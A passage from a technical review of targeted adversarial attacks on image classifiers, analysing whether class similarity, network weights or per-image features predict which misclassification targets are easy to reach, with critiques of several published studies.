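A larger omission is that attackers change pixels and not features. For a small change δ to the pixels, the features change by roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives that records how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. Under the L2 norm, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is then about

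‖δ‖ ≈ d / G, with G = ‖Jᵀ(w_g − w_t)‖ / ‖w_g − w_t‖

G is the gain from pixels to features in the direction w_g − w_t. (Under the L∞ norm, the required ε is about d · ‖w_g − w_t‖ divided by the sum of the absolute values of Jᵀ(w_g − w_t).) A target at 0.32a with a gain of 1 needs about the same pixel change as a target at 0.77a with a gain of 2.4. So a class that is far away in feature space can still be an easy target if small pixel changes move the features quickly toward it. The formula is an approximation that holds only while J stays roughly constant.

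J depends on the image and on every layer before the last, so the weights are also a limited guide to which of two models is more vulnerable. A cosine of 0.8 means a distance of 0.32a in both models, but a and G can differ between them, so the attacks may need changes of very different sizes.

### Adding the pixels back with sample images

The adversarial distance that Papernot and colleagues proposed can be read as a rough attempt to include the gain. For an image X with M pixels and a target t, it is

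A(X, t) = 1 − (1/M) · Σᵢ 1[S(X, t)ᵢ > 0]

Here S(X, t)ᵢ is positive if brightening pixel i would help the attack, and zero otherwise. Their images had 784 pixels, so if S were positive for 196 of them, A would be 0.75. In practice they counted pairs of pixels, because their attack changed pixels in pairs. The measure ignores the size of each pixel's effect, so it is a coarse substitute for G, but it uses derivatives taken through the whole network. Because a non-linear network has different derivatives at different images, the measure also needs sample images.

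To find out whether A predicted anything, Papernot and colleagues needed a measure of how hard each pair of digits really was. They ran their attack under nine limits on the share of pixels it could alter, from 0.3 to 38.3 percent, with 9,000 attacked images at each limit. For every pair they recorded the targeted success rate τ and the average share of pixels altered, D, and defined hardness as

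H(g, t) = ∫ D(τ) dτ

They approximated the integral by adding up trapezoids between the nine measurements. Using a range of limits is a strength, because with a single limit of 14.5 percent, 97.1 percent of their attacks succeeded, which would have shown little about which pairs were hard. One weakness is that the integral stops at the highest success rate a pair reached, so a pair that stalls at 50 percent adds nothing for the other half of the range and can look easier than it is.

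The lopsided results for 1 and 8 were part of a wider pattern that no similarity score would produce. Like 8, the digits 0 and 2 were hard to turn into any other digit, while 7 and 9 were as easy to change as 1. As a target, 7 was very hard to reach, while 0 and 9 were easy. Much of the difficulty therefore depended on the source or target digit alone, rather than on the pair.

Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. Images in the hard pairs needed more change to leave the true class, but then needed about as much further change to reach the target as images in other pairs. They connect this with the network's greater confidence in some true classes. In the geometry above, that confidence corresponds to a. Because a is the same for every target of a given image, it helps to identify the digits that are hardest to attack, but not which target is most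 dangerous for a given digit.

There are two reasons to be careful with their conclusion that A predicts hardness. First, they compared the two grids by eye and calculated no correlation. Second, A counts entries in the same map that their attack uses to choose its first pixels, so some agreement was likely from the start. They did not test A against a different kind of attack, and hardness changes with the attack. When they darkened pixels instead of brightening them, the success rate dropped to 64.7 percent.

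They also suggested measuring a whole network's robustness by the smallest A over all images and targets. That would allow comparisons between models, but they worked with one network, so they could not try such a comparison.

### A map of susceptible classes

Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, also used sample images, but they measured the distances between them instead of the derivatives. They wanted to name the k classes into which a model's images were most likely to fall under attack, on the hypothesis that attacked images move to neighbouring classes. They tried four distances:

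- the distance between the centres of two classes, after a method called t-SNE had flattened the data to two dimensions;
- the ordinary Euclidean distance between the centres, without flattening;
- the same distance multiplied by a term for the angle between the centres (as printed, the formula takes the cosine of a cosine, so the term can only vary between 0.54 and 1);
- the hopping distance, for which they linked each image to its nearest neighbours and counted the links from an image of one class to the closest image of another.

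Pan and colleagues describe this as an analysis of the model's feature space. In their notation, however, the space has one dimension for each input feature, and the model seems to affect the analysis only through the labels it predicts for the images. If so, their distances measure how alike the images are more than they measure anything inside the network.

They used the distances to build an "adversarial map", a graph that joins two classes if the distance between them is no more than a "forbidden distance". They say an attack can't succeed beyond this distance, which they set from the average hopping distance in the training data. They then give each neighbour on the map a probability that falls with distance, and add up each target's probabilities over all true classes to find the most susceptible targets. This produces one list for the whole model rather than a ranking for each true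 class.

Their evidence for the forbidden distance is that the average distance images moved stayed below it as they strengthened the attack. But many individual images can exceed a limit even when the average does not, and the formal proof that attacks reach only neighbours on the map assumes the limit holds.

The paper tests the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. The hopping distance worked best, and the paper recommends listing four classes.

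| Dataset and network | Accuracy of the four-class list |
|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 55.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, simplified ImageNet network | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 99.9% |

Pan and colleagues don't define accuracy precisely, but it most naturally means the share of misclassified images whose new label is on the list. Four classes chosen at random would include the new label 40 percent of the time on average, so the MNIST result is only modestly better than chance. They attribute the difference to the digits forming well-separated groups, whereas the CIFAR-10 classes overlap. The near-perfect results could also come from sink classes. If FGSM sends most images to a few labels, a list of four that includes them will score highly even if the distances between pairs are wrong.

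They used only FGSM, and they justify this by noting that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. But transfer between models doesn't show that different attacks lead to the same classes, and the results of Mopuri and colleagues suggest that they often don't. The attacks were also untargeted, so the experiment can't show how hard it would have been to reach the classes not on the list.

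### When all classes are equally far apart

An estimate from the weights works only if some pairs of classes have higher cosines than others, and training can shrink those differences. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Filus and Żarski (2025) followed six networks through training on a hundred ImageNet classes. The cosines between each class and its closest neighbours rose quickly at first, peaked after about 15 passes through the data in convolutional networks and about 40 in transformers, and then declined. The lowest cosines fell at first and then rose. Agreement with WordNet also rose sharply at first and then fell slightly. Filus and Żarski suggest that after learning which classes resemble each other, the networks learn to tell the similar ones apart, which pushes those classes' weight vectors towards right angles.

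The limiting case is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed when they kept training networks after the error on the training images had practically vanished. They trained networks of three types on seven datasets, ImageNet among them, and found four changes that went together:

- The features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
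- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. With three classes they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, with four to the corners of a tetrahedron.
- The classifier weights line up with the class means.
- The network ends up choosing whichever class mean is nearest.

For C classes, the cosine between any two weight vectors tends to −1/(C − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for a thousand. The simplified formula then gives every pair of classes the same distance, 0.75a in a ten-class network and 0.71a in a thousand-class network. Papyan and colleagues conclude that there is "no tendency towards higher confusion between any two classes" than any other two. In such a network, similarity in the weights can't be used to rank pairs of classes. A computer could still produce a static score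 by sorting a thousand nearly identical cosines, but the order would reflect tiny leftover differences that may or may not mean anything.

Real networks only partly reach this state. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the signs of collapse appear before the training error reaches zero and then strengthen gradually. GoogLeNet is clearly some way from full collapse, because its cosines range from −0.25 to above 0.2. So are networks in which "sunglass" and "sunglasses" stand out as a close pair. Anyone using the weights can check this in seconds by looking at the spread of the cosines. If the spread is very narrow, the ranking is not very reliable.

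But equal angles in the last layer don't make all targets equally easy. Papyan and colleagues describe the features of training images, and an attack moves an image's features away from where training put them. Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found that small attacks destroy the regular arrangement and that attacked images "leap" from one corner of it to another. If all the corners are equally far apart, the angles between the weights can't explain why an image leaps to one corner more easily than to another. Any such difference would have to come from the gain in the earlier layers, where a cat may still be easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane. A fully collapsed network could therefore have easy and hard targets that can't be identified from its classifier weights.

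## The case for testing image by image

A tester who can't identify the easy targets from a model's weights can still attack real images and count the successes. The results may not reduce to one vulnerability score per pair of classes. Getting a model to classify a ship as a plane can be much easier than getting it to classify a plane as a ship, and one photograph of a ship can be much easier to attack than another. If these differences are large, a table with one entry per pair will mislead people even if every entry is carefully measured. The evidence for this is scattered across papers that were mostly about other things, such as new attacks.

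### Both directions of the same pair

*Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (Jere, Rossi and colleagues, 2019) has the most useful data. It includes two grids for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, one showing how difficult each pair is to attack and the other showing the pair's WordNet similarity. The attack draws scratches on an image and evolves the pixel values along them by trial and error. It uses only the probabilities that the model returns, so the researchers measured difficulty by the average number of queries, or runs of the model, that the attack needed to succeed. The model they attacked was a ResNet-50 with 94 percent accuracy on ordinary images.

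| Easier direction | Queries | Queries in the other direction | WordNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog to cat | 677 | 1,169 | 0.200 |
| ship to plane | 704 | 3,157 | 0.167 |
| deer to bird | 792 | 1,543 | 0.125 |
| bird to plane | 889 | 1,456 | 0.067 |
| truck to car | 1,400 | 2,462 | 0.333 |
| deer to car | 1,480 | 6,393 | 0.053 |

The similarities match WordNet's path similarity, which is the same in both directions, but the number of queries differs between directions by a factor of more than four for ship and plane, and also for deer and car. A higher similarity score doesn't reliably mean fewer queries either. Truck and car have the highest score in the grid, yet turning a deer into a bird took little more than half as many queries as turning a truck into a car.

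Jere and colleagues didn't calculate a correlation, but their grids contain the data for one. Over all 90 ordered pairs, the correlation between similarity and queries is about −0.48, so WordNet similarity accounts for a little under a quarter of the variance in queries. A better similarity source could account for more, but a score that gives both directions of a pair the same value can at best predict their average. The gaps between the two directions make up about 44 percent of the variance in this grid, so no symmetric score, whether it comes from WordNet, a language model or cosines between weight vectors, could account for more than the remaining 56 percent.

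Much of the asymmetry comes from individual classes. The next table gives the average number of queries for each class as the true class and as the target. It also lists the target that WordNet ranks as most similar to each class, and where that target falls among the nine possible targets, from easiest (1st) to hardest (9th).

| Class | Queries as true class | Queries as target | Most similar in WordNet | Easiest target |
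|---|---|---|---|---|
| plane | 2,887 | 2,004 | ship (7th) | bird |
| car | 4,370 | 1,970 | truck (1st) | truck |
| bird | 2,223 | 2,152 | frog (5th) | plane |
| cat | 2,146 | 2,329 | dog (2nd) | bird |
| deer | 1,607 | 3,328 | horse (6th) | bird |
| dog | 2,422 | 2,518 | cat (1st) | cat |
| frog | 2,475 | 2,926 | bird (1st) | bird |
| horse | 2,889 | 3,220 | deer (6th) | dog |
| ship | 2,241 | 4,222 | plane (1st) | plane |
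| truck | 4,344 | 2,935 | car (1st) | car |

Cars are the hardest images to attack, but "car" is the easiest label to reach. Deer are the other way round, the easiest images to attack and the second hardest target. (The hardness matrix that Papernot and colleagues made for handwritten digits has similar lopsided classes.)

WordNet does better on the measures in the last two columns than on the correlation. The class it ranks as most similar is the easiest target for five of the ten classes, when random guessing would get about one right. It is worse at predicting the hardest targets. For all six animals, the least similar class in WordNet is "plane", but on average that target is slightly easier than a random one, and for birds it is the easiest of all.

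Jere and colleagues conjecture that attacks are easier between similar classes, such as truck and car, cat and dog, and bird and plane. The last pair has a similarity of only 0.067 in WordNet, although both fly. They conclude that similarity probably plays a major role but that a simple tree like WordNet doesn't capture it well enough, and they call for better measures. This is plausible, and Filus and Cruz-Duarte later tried language models as one such measure. But almost any two classes are alike in some respect, so if we look for a resemblance after seeing which attacks were easy, we will usually find one. We can therefore test the conjecture only if we fix the measure of similarity before the attack.

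### How much weight the grid can bear

The grid rests on 500 attacked images, 50 for each target class, which leaves five or six for each ordered pair. If five planes each need 500 queries to be misclassified as ships and a sixth needs 10,000, the average is about 2,080, more than four times what a typical plane needs. Some of the 44 percent must therefore be due to chance. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), a paper on satellite images, warns that a high success rate for a class is informative only when the class has enough examples. The same applies to query counts. The averages for a whole true class or target class cover about 50 images, so they are more reliable than those for single cells.

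The cells also leave out the attacks that failed, so a pair with many failures can look easier than it is.

The grid was also made with an unusual attack, in a version that lets the pixel values along a scratch go outside the range an image file can store. Only about 21 percent of the successful CIFAR-10 attacks of this kind stayed within that range. When Jere and colleagues clipped the others back into it, 70 percent of those images were classified correctly again. A grid made with PGD might look quite different.

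Other attacks partly support the claim that direction matters. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images on each of three networks, changing a single pixel per image and targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. They describe their grids of class pairs as approximately symmetric, which counts against the claim as a general rule. They also list exceptions, including "ship". Ship images were easy to move into other classes, but images of other classes were hard to move into "ship", as Jere and colleagues also found with another network and another attack.

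A later study of the same kind of attack, *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021), found that trucks were among the hardest images to attack on two networks and cars on the third. These are also the two hardest true classes in the grid above. The hardest label to reach was different on each network ("bird", "truck" and "ship"). The study also tested limits on where the attacked pixel could be. With no limit, some pairs, such as dog to cat, were much more vulnerable than others. Most of them still were when the pixel had to be on the object, but those pairs no longer stood out when it had to be in the background. So easy pairs seem to be easy because the attack can change the object, and how much of the picture the object fills varies from one photograph to the next.

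With more classes, the differences between targets can be large. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested an attack built with CLIP on five networks trained on CIFAR-100. Depending on the network, the attack succeeded on 85 to 96 percent of images when the target was "bicycle", but on only 15 to 27 percent when it was "road". The paper suggests that networks recognise some classes by their colours or other coarse features, which a small change can't easily imitate. If so, "road" is a hard target because of what roads look like, and comparing it with the true class adds little to a prediction.

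This is a problem for pair similarity but not for advance estimates in general. Someone could measure once how hard it is to move images into and out of each class, then adjust the similarity scores for this. The estimate would no longer come before any testing, because the measurement would require attacking some images, though perhaps far fewer than testing every pair would.

### Differences between images

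Corrections for classes and directions don't help if the images within a class differ too much. The boundary distance includes a term specific to each image, and experiments suggest that this term is often large.

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) attacked the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. They used PGD, MIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack on each network, then checked whether the resulting images also fooled the other six. For each attack, an image could transfer from one network to another at most 42 times. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than 5 times, while 1,743 transferred more than 25 times. Random noise or a change of contrast alone changed the label of about half the images on at least one network.

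Researchers usually test ImageNet attacks on a sample of images, most often 1,000. Ozbulak and colleagues drew such a sample 10,000 times, and for some pairs of networks the transfer rate differed by as much as 12.5 percentage points between the luckiest and the unluckiest draw. That is the gap between two extremes out of 10,000, so two ordinary samples would differ by much less. It is still a warning for anybody who compares two similarity sources on separate sets of images. (Filus and Cruz-Duarte used the same images for every source, which avoids this particular trouble.)

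The experiment has two limits here. The samples mixed all the ImageNet classes, so part of the variation comes from the classes and not from the individual images. Also, although each attack aimed at a random target, Ozbulak and colleagues counted any wrong label on the second network as a success. If an attack failed, they gave the same image another target, up to five times, to avoid difficult combinations of image and target. That was sensible for their purpose, but a tester of targeted attacks wants to know about those combinations.

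The clearest numbers on variation inside one class come from the neighbouring field of data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model mislabels a chosen image. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) took 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10 and aimed each at the nine other classes, with eight trials for each of the 900 cases. The average success rate was 79 percent, but the attack succeeded every time in 59 percent of cases and less than 40 percent of the time in another 17 percent. Some of this variation comes from the choice of target class, which had a significant effect. These rates don't measure how often attacks on a finished model succeed, but they show that the average for a class can be far from the rate for most of its images.

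On a given network, images that are hard to attack with one method tend to be hard to attack with others, at least when any wrong label will do. Without this consistency, testing image by image would be of little use, because each new attack would reorder the results. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) measured the smallest change to each image that altered its label, using FGSM and five other attacks on three networks and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The rank correlation between FGSM and each of the other attacks was between 0.82 and 0.95.

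Raina and Gales also tried to predict an image's difficulty without attacking it. They called an image attackable if a change below 0.05 was enough to fool the model, and robust if it took more than 0.39. They trained a small detector to recognise both kinds from three networks' representations of the images, then tested it on a fourth network that was not used in training. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of cases it found, and has a maximum of 1. On CIFAR-100, the detector scored 0.83 for images that were attackable on all four networks and 0.57 for images that were robust on all four. The fourth network's confidence in its own prediction did nearly as well for the attackable images (0.79) but scored only 0.03 for the robust ones. When Raina and Gales measured difficulty with PGD, the detector scored only 0.23 for robust images.

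A simpler clue is the model's prediction for the unaltered image. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second highest class probability by the highest, so a value near 1 means the top two classes were almost equally probable. Under PGD, this ratio had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of successful transfers and −0.64 with the L2 size of the change needed. The correlations are moderate, but computing the ratio takes only one run of the model per image.

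Examining an image therefore gives a fair amount of information about how vulnerable the model is to a targeted attack on it, even without running the attack. But this estimate requires the image, so it can't be made from two class names alone.

### When a class average is enough

Class averages are still useful. In Jere and colleagues' grid, attacks from one animal to another or one vehicle to another took about 1,960 queries on average, while attacks between the two groups took about 3,460. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found a similar pattern on six datasets, using models trained to resist attacks. Under attack, those models often confused cats with dogs, but almost never dogs with trucks. A developer can use averages like these to decide which confusions deserve more training data, even if images in the same class differ in how easy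 they are to attack.

Averages over many images are also more stable than results for single images. When Ozbulak and colleagues resampled their data, the typical sample of 1,000 images closely matched the full set of 19,025. In a comparison of four similarity sources over a thousand classes, variation between images is mostly noise that cancels out.

How well a class pair's average success rate reflects the risk depends on who picks the image. If the attacker has to work with whatever passes in front of a camera, the average is close to the risk. An attacker who can pick one photograph out of a thousand will pick the easiest, so the average is a poor guide to the risk. Suppose an attack from "ship" to "plane" works on 5 percent of photographs. A table of averages would rank the pair as fairly safe, but an attacker with fifty pictures of ships would expect to find two or three that work.

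### Letting the image choose the target

If images differ so much, perhaps the target should be chosen separately for each one. The best recent evidence comes from *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026), which studies attacks that see only the model's output probabilities and succeed with any wrong label. Such an attack usually just lowers the probability of the true class. The freed probability spreads over many other classes, and the attack wastes queries switching between them. Tariolle and Yger ran the attack untargeted for a short while, then made the wrong class with the highest probability the target for the rest of the run.

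The test covered 100 ImageNet images and five ordinary networks. The table shows the results of two attacks, SimBA and Square Attack, on ResNet-50, where the gains were largest. SimBA tries small changes one after another and keeps those that help, while Square Attack adds random square patches.

| Target | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43% | 81% |
| a random wrong class | 14% | 53% |
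| the class ahead early in the attack | 70% | 94% |
| the class where an untargeted run had ended up | 70% | 95% |

These percentages are fooling rates, meaning that a run counted as a success as soon as the label changed to anything. The early leader does about as well as the last row, which uses information that no real attacker has. A random target does far worse than no target, so the benefit comes from choosing a good target for the image, not from committing to one.

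The exploratory phase added little to the attack's success. When Tariolle and Yger skipped it and targeted the second most probable class for the unaltered image, SimBA succeeded on 79 percent of the images, compared with 80 percent with exploration. Square Attack succeeded on 96 percent either way. This makes sense because the gap between the model's top two scores already includes the image-specific part of the boundary distance.

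Using an image-dependent target did not improve Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, or Square Attack with a loss function that already tracks the strongest rival class. Both can guide their search to some extent without a fixed target, so the advantage of an image-dependent target depends partly on how crude the attack is.

But Filus and Cruz-Duarte's objections to targeting the least likely class apply equally to the second most probable one. If 70 percent of these attacks succeed against ResNet-50 and 52 percent against a vision transformer, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the different targets. The method also doesn't help a defender who fears one particular confusion, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, because it picks whichever target is convenient.

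The reply is good for targeted tests and for comparisons between models. It is weaker for measuring how easily a model can fail at all, because a fixed target that suits few of the images will make the model look safer than it is. A tester could also use both methods, attacking every image once with the target from the table and once with the model's second-ranked class, and report both rates.

Tariolle and Yger compared their targets with random ones but not with the most similar class according to WordNet, CLIP or the weights, which is the comparison that would matter most here. Mopuri and colleagues observed that the classes a model ranks highest are usually similar, so the second-ranked class may often be the most similar one. In that case, a class-level table already captures much of what testing the image would reveal. But if the two classes seldom match, a tester who relies on the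 table will miss the easiest target for most images.

On two networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, the choice of target made no significant difference. For most of the 50 images, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never succeeded. On one of these networks, a ResNet-50, Square Attack failed on 21 or 22 images whether it had no target, aimed for the class that led early in the run, or aimed for the class an untargeted run had reached. It failed on almost the same images each time. A table of good targets would not have helped an attacker there or helped a defender identify which images were safe.

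## Whether agreement between static and dynamic scores shows prediction

A defender can use a table of targets as advance warning only if the scores behind it match the results of later attacks. Filus and Cruz-Duarte argue that they do, because the static score, which needs no images, follows the same pattern as the dynamic score, which comes from real attacks. This agreement does not by itself show prediction, since both scores take their ranks from the same weights and, under an attack that always succeeds, average the same ranks.

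### Splitting the dynamic score

The dynamic score is an average over attacked images, so we can separate the images that reached their targets from the images that did not. Filus and Cruz-Duarte don't do this, but the split follows from the definition of their metric. Call the targeted success rate T. Let H be the average normalised rank of the predicted labels among the images that hit their targets, and M the same average among the images that missed. Then

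dynamic score = T · H + (1 − T) · M

A missed image adds 0 to M if it keeps its correct label. If it gets a third label, it adds that label's rank.

Suppose every attack succeeds. Then T is 1, M drops out, and H is the average rank of all the targets. This is the same as the static score, except that the static score counts each class once and the dynamic score counts each image once. For the same mix of classes, the two scores are equal by definition, no matter how good the similarity source is. Even targets picked at random from the list of labels would give perfect agreement.

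In an invented example, source A picks targets with an average rank of 0.60 in the victim's ordering, and source B's targets average 0.50. One attack succeeds on all 100 images. Another succeeds on only one image, whose target happens to have the average rank, and leaves the other 99 with labels whose ranks average 0.10.

| | Static score | Dynamic score at 100% success | Dynamic score at 1% success |
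|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.105 |
| Source B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.104 |

For source A at 1 percent success, the sum is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.10. Nearly all of it comes from failed attacks, and the gap between the sources has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.001. The dynamic score mostly reflects where failed attacks end up, which may have little to do with the target. Ozbulak and colleagues, who aimed their attacks at random classes, noticed that many of their images ended up in classes close in meaning to the true one.

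The middle of the range is a bigger problem for the argument. If similar targets are easier to reach, a source that picks more distant targets has a higher static score, which raises its dynamic score, but a lower success rate, which lowers it. Suppose source A's targets average 0.90 and 10 percent of attacks reach them, source B's average 0.50 and 60 percent reach them, and the misses again average 0.10. A's dynamic score is then 0.18 and B's is 0.34. A has the higher static score but the lower dynamic score, even though similarity correctly predicted that A's targets would be harder to reach.

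For the least similar targets, agreement between the two scores is poor evidence of prediction. The scores have to agree only when the attack succeeds for every target, and then there is no difference between targets to predict.

### Results by attack

The averages over fifteen combinations of attack and victim don't show how much of the published agreement has this trivial cause, but Filus and Cruz-Duarte also give the success rates for each combination. The table below shows the targeted success rates with CLIP's targets. Each cell gives the rate for the most similar target first, then the rate for the least similar.

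| Attack | EfficientNetV2B0 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| MIM | 0.99 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.28 / 0.01 | 0.47 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.01 |
| FGSM | 0.27 / 0.01 | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.12 / 0.00 |
| SPSA | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.01 | 0.23 / 0.00 |

PGD is saturated on all three victims. Filus and Cruz-Duarte write that for PGD "the impact of the label choice is negligible", but they don't mention that this makes the agreement between the scores automatic in every PGD run. MIM is close to saturated on two victims and intermediate on ResNet50V2, where success falls from 0.94 to 0.80 when the target is the least similar class. The fooling rate on ResNet50V2 is 0.98 for both kinds of target, so about 18 percent of the images aimed at their least similar class ended up in some third class.

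The other three attacks mostly fail, in different ways. The Carlini-Wagner attack's fooling rate and targeted success rate are nearly equal, so when it misses its target, the label almost always stays the same and the miss adds almost nothing to the dynamic score. FGSM and SPSA change the label on 88 to 97 percent of images even when they aim at CLIP's least similar targets, but they reach those targets at most 1 percent of the time. Their dynamic scores therefore describe classes that are neither the original nor the target.

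(Ordinary mistakes get into the dynamic score too. In one of the runs with CLIP's least similar targets, the attack changed only 0.57 percent of labels. If the model had classified every image correctly beforehand, the dynamic score for that run could not have exceeded 0.0057, but the lowest score among CLIP's least similar runs is 0.0124.)

For CLIP's least similar targets, two of the five attacks, MIM and PGD, make up six of the fifteen runs and about 98 percent of the successful attacks. The paper doesn't list the dynamic score for each run, so their share of it can only be estimated. If all six runs scored near CLIP's highest values (0.57 for the least similar targets and 0.23 for the most similar), they would account for a little over 70 percent of the gap between the two averages. This rough estimate suggests that the dynamic score follows the static score largely because MIM and PGD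 nearly always succeed.

The success rates of the other attacks are better evidence because the static score is not calculated from them, so the two would not agree automatically. Here are the average targeted success rates over the nine runs with Carlini-Wagner, FGSM and SPSA.

| Similarity source | Most similar targets | Least similar targets |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| CLIP | 0.26 | 0.01 |
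| BERT | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| TinyLLAMA | 0.11 | 0.02 |

When the saturated and nearly saturated attacks are excluded, similarity has a much larger effect than the overall averages suggest. The remaining attacks reach CLIP's most similar targets almost twenty times as often as its least similar ones. The order of the sources still fits the reported static scores. Attacks reach TinyLLAMA's most similar targets less often than those of any other source, and the least similar targets they reach least often are CLIP's. Even under MIM on ResNet50V2, the four sources are in the same order as under the weak attacks, for both the most and the least similar targets.

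The real signal here is in the success rates, not in the match between static and dynamic scores. But it comes from only four sources, which can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. The sources also share their images and victims, so fifteen runs give much less independent evidence than fifteen separate experiments would.

### Why the Carlini-Wagner attack failed so often

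The Carlini-Wagner results look odd because, with CLIP's targets, the attack reached even the most similar class on less than half of the images. It never failed in the original experiments, and *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) calls it one of the strongest attacks so far and notes that it succeeds more often than other types on ordinary models.

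The attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, but it needs enough computation and a suitable value of c, the constant that balances reaching the target against keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner searched for c in 20 rounds of 10,000 optimisation steps each, though they found that 1,000 steps usually came close to the best result. When they tried fixed values of c on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1. A run with very few steps, or with c too low, would stop before it reached a distant target.

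That is probably what happened in the 2025 experiment, but the paper doesn't state the number of steps, the range of c or the ε of the other attacks, and refers readers to a code repository. The notes that iitis published with the code for the 2024 paper describe notebooks for generating targets and don't give attack settings either. Without the settings, we can't tell whether a success rate of 0.01 means that the target was far away or that the attack stopped early. It may well mean both, since an attack that stops early will miss the far targets first.

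Carlini and Wagner showed how much results depend on the attack by comparing seven versions of the function f, which measures how far the attack still is from success. Two versions differ only in whether they measure the gap between the target and the highest-scoring other class in the model's output probabilities or in its logits. These are the results on a digit classifier for the easiest target, a random one and the hardest.

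| What the attack compares | Success: easiest, random, hardest | Average L2 change: easiest, random, hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 80%, 44%, 18% | 4.55, 3.22, 2.93 |
| Logits | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.94, 3.47, 6.03 |

The second row shows that the attack can reach all of the hardest targets if it makes about three times the change that the easiest targets need. The first row alone would suggest that the hardest targets are usually out of reach.

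The averages in the first row are also misleading. The change seems to get smaller as the targets get harder because Carlini and Wagner average only over successful attacks, which for hard targets leaves only the easiest images.

### The size of the change as a measure of difficulty

A success rate can therefore separate easy targets from hard ones only if the attack sometimes fails, whereas the average size of the change can do so only if the attack almost never fails or the tester has some way to count the failures.

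These are further results from the original Carlini-Wagner attacks, all with a 100% success rate. For ImageNet, the columns show untargeted attacks and attacks targeting a random class or the least likely class.

| Dataset and measure of change | Easiest | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
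| ImageNet, altered pixels (L0) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

These success rates are all 100 percent, but some targets are clearly harder to reach than others, and how much harder depends on the norm. On ImageNet, reaching the least likely class takes about 2.5 times as much change as an untargeted attack under L∞, but more than 100 times as many altered pixels under L0. A statement such as "this target is twice as hard" therefore needs to specify the norm, though changing the norm may affect the order of the targets less than it affects the ratios.

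The L∞ row also helps explain why PGD is saturated. A change of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the conventional budget of ε = 16 is more than six times as large. If Filus and Cruz-Duarte used anything like that budget, an attack as good as PGD could easily reach nearly every target. With a much smaller ε, the same attack might have separated the easy targets from the hard ones.

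Other researchers have used the size of the change in this way. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) chose the Carlini-Wagner attack because it succeeded every time on the paper's data, which allowed a consistent comparison between models. The paper set the attack's confidence parameter to 0, so that the attack looked for the shortest distance from an image to the target class, and used these distances to study the vulnerability between pairs of classes such as 3 and 8. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) made a comparison closer to the one a static score needs. It introduced CLEVER, a robustness score that doesn't depend on any particular attack, and compared it with the average changes that two attacks needed on 11 networks, with and without targets. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so the paper could compare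 CLEVER's estimates with a measured difficulty. CLEVER needs images, but the static score could be checked in the same way.

There may be less for class similarity to predict in large images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same pictures to several resolutions and attacked networks at each one. They report that forcing a particular wrong label takes only slightly more change to the image than forcing any wrong label, and that the difference shrinks as images get larger. This is hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results, in which attacks with random targets needed three times as much L2 change as attacks with no target.

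Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues separate the average over all class pairs from the most difficult pairs, and a small average can hide a few pairs that are very hard. Still, if they are right about the average, a typical target in a high-resolution image adds little difficulty for the attacker, and a table of class similarities is useful mainly for the extreme pairs.

### No random targets

Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran no attacks on random targets, so they had no baseline for comparing the most and least similar targets. The least similar targets may be unusually hard, or they may be ordinary and only the most similar ones unusually easy.

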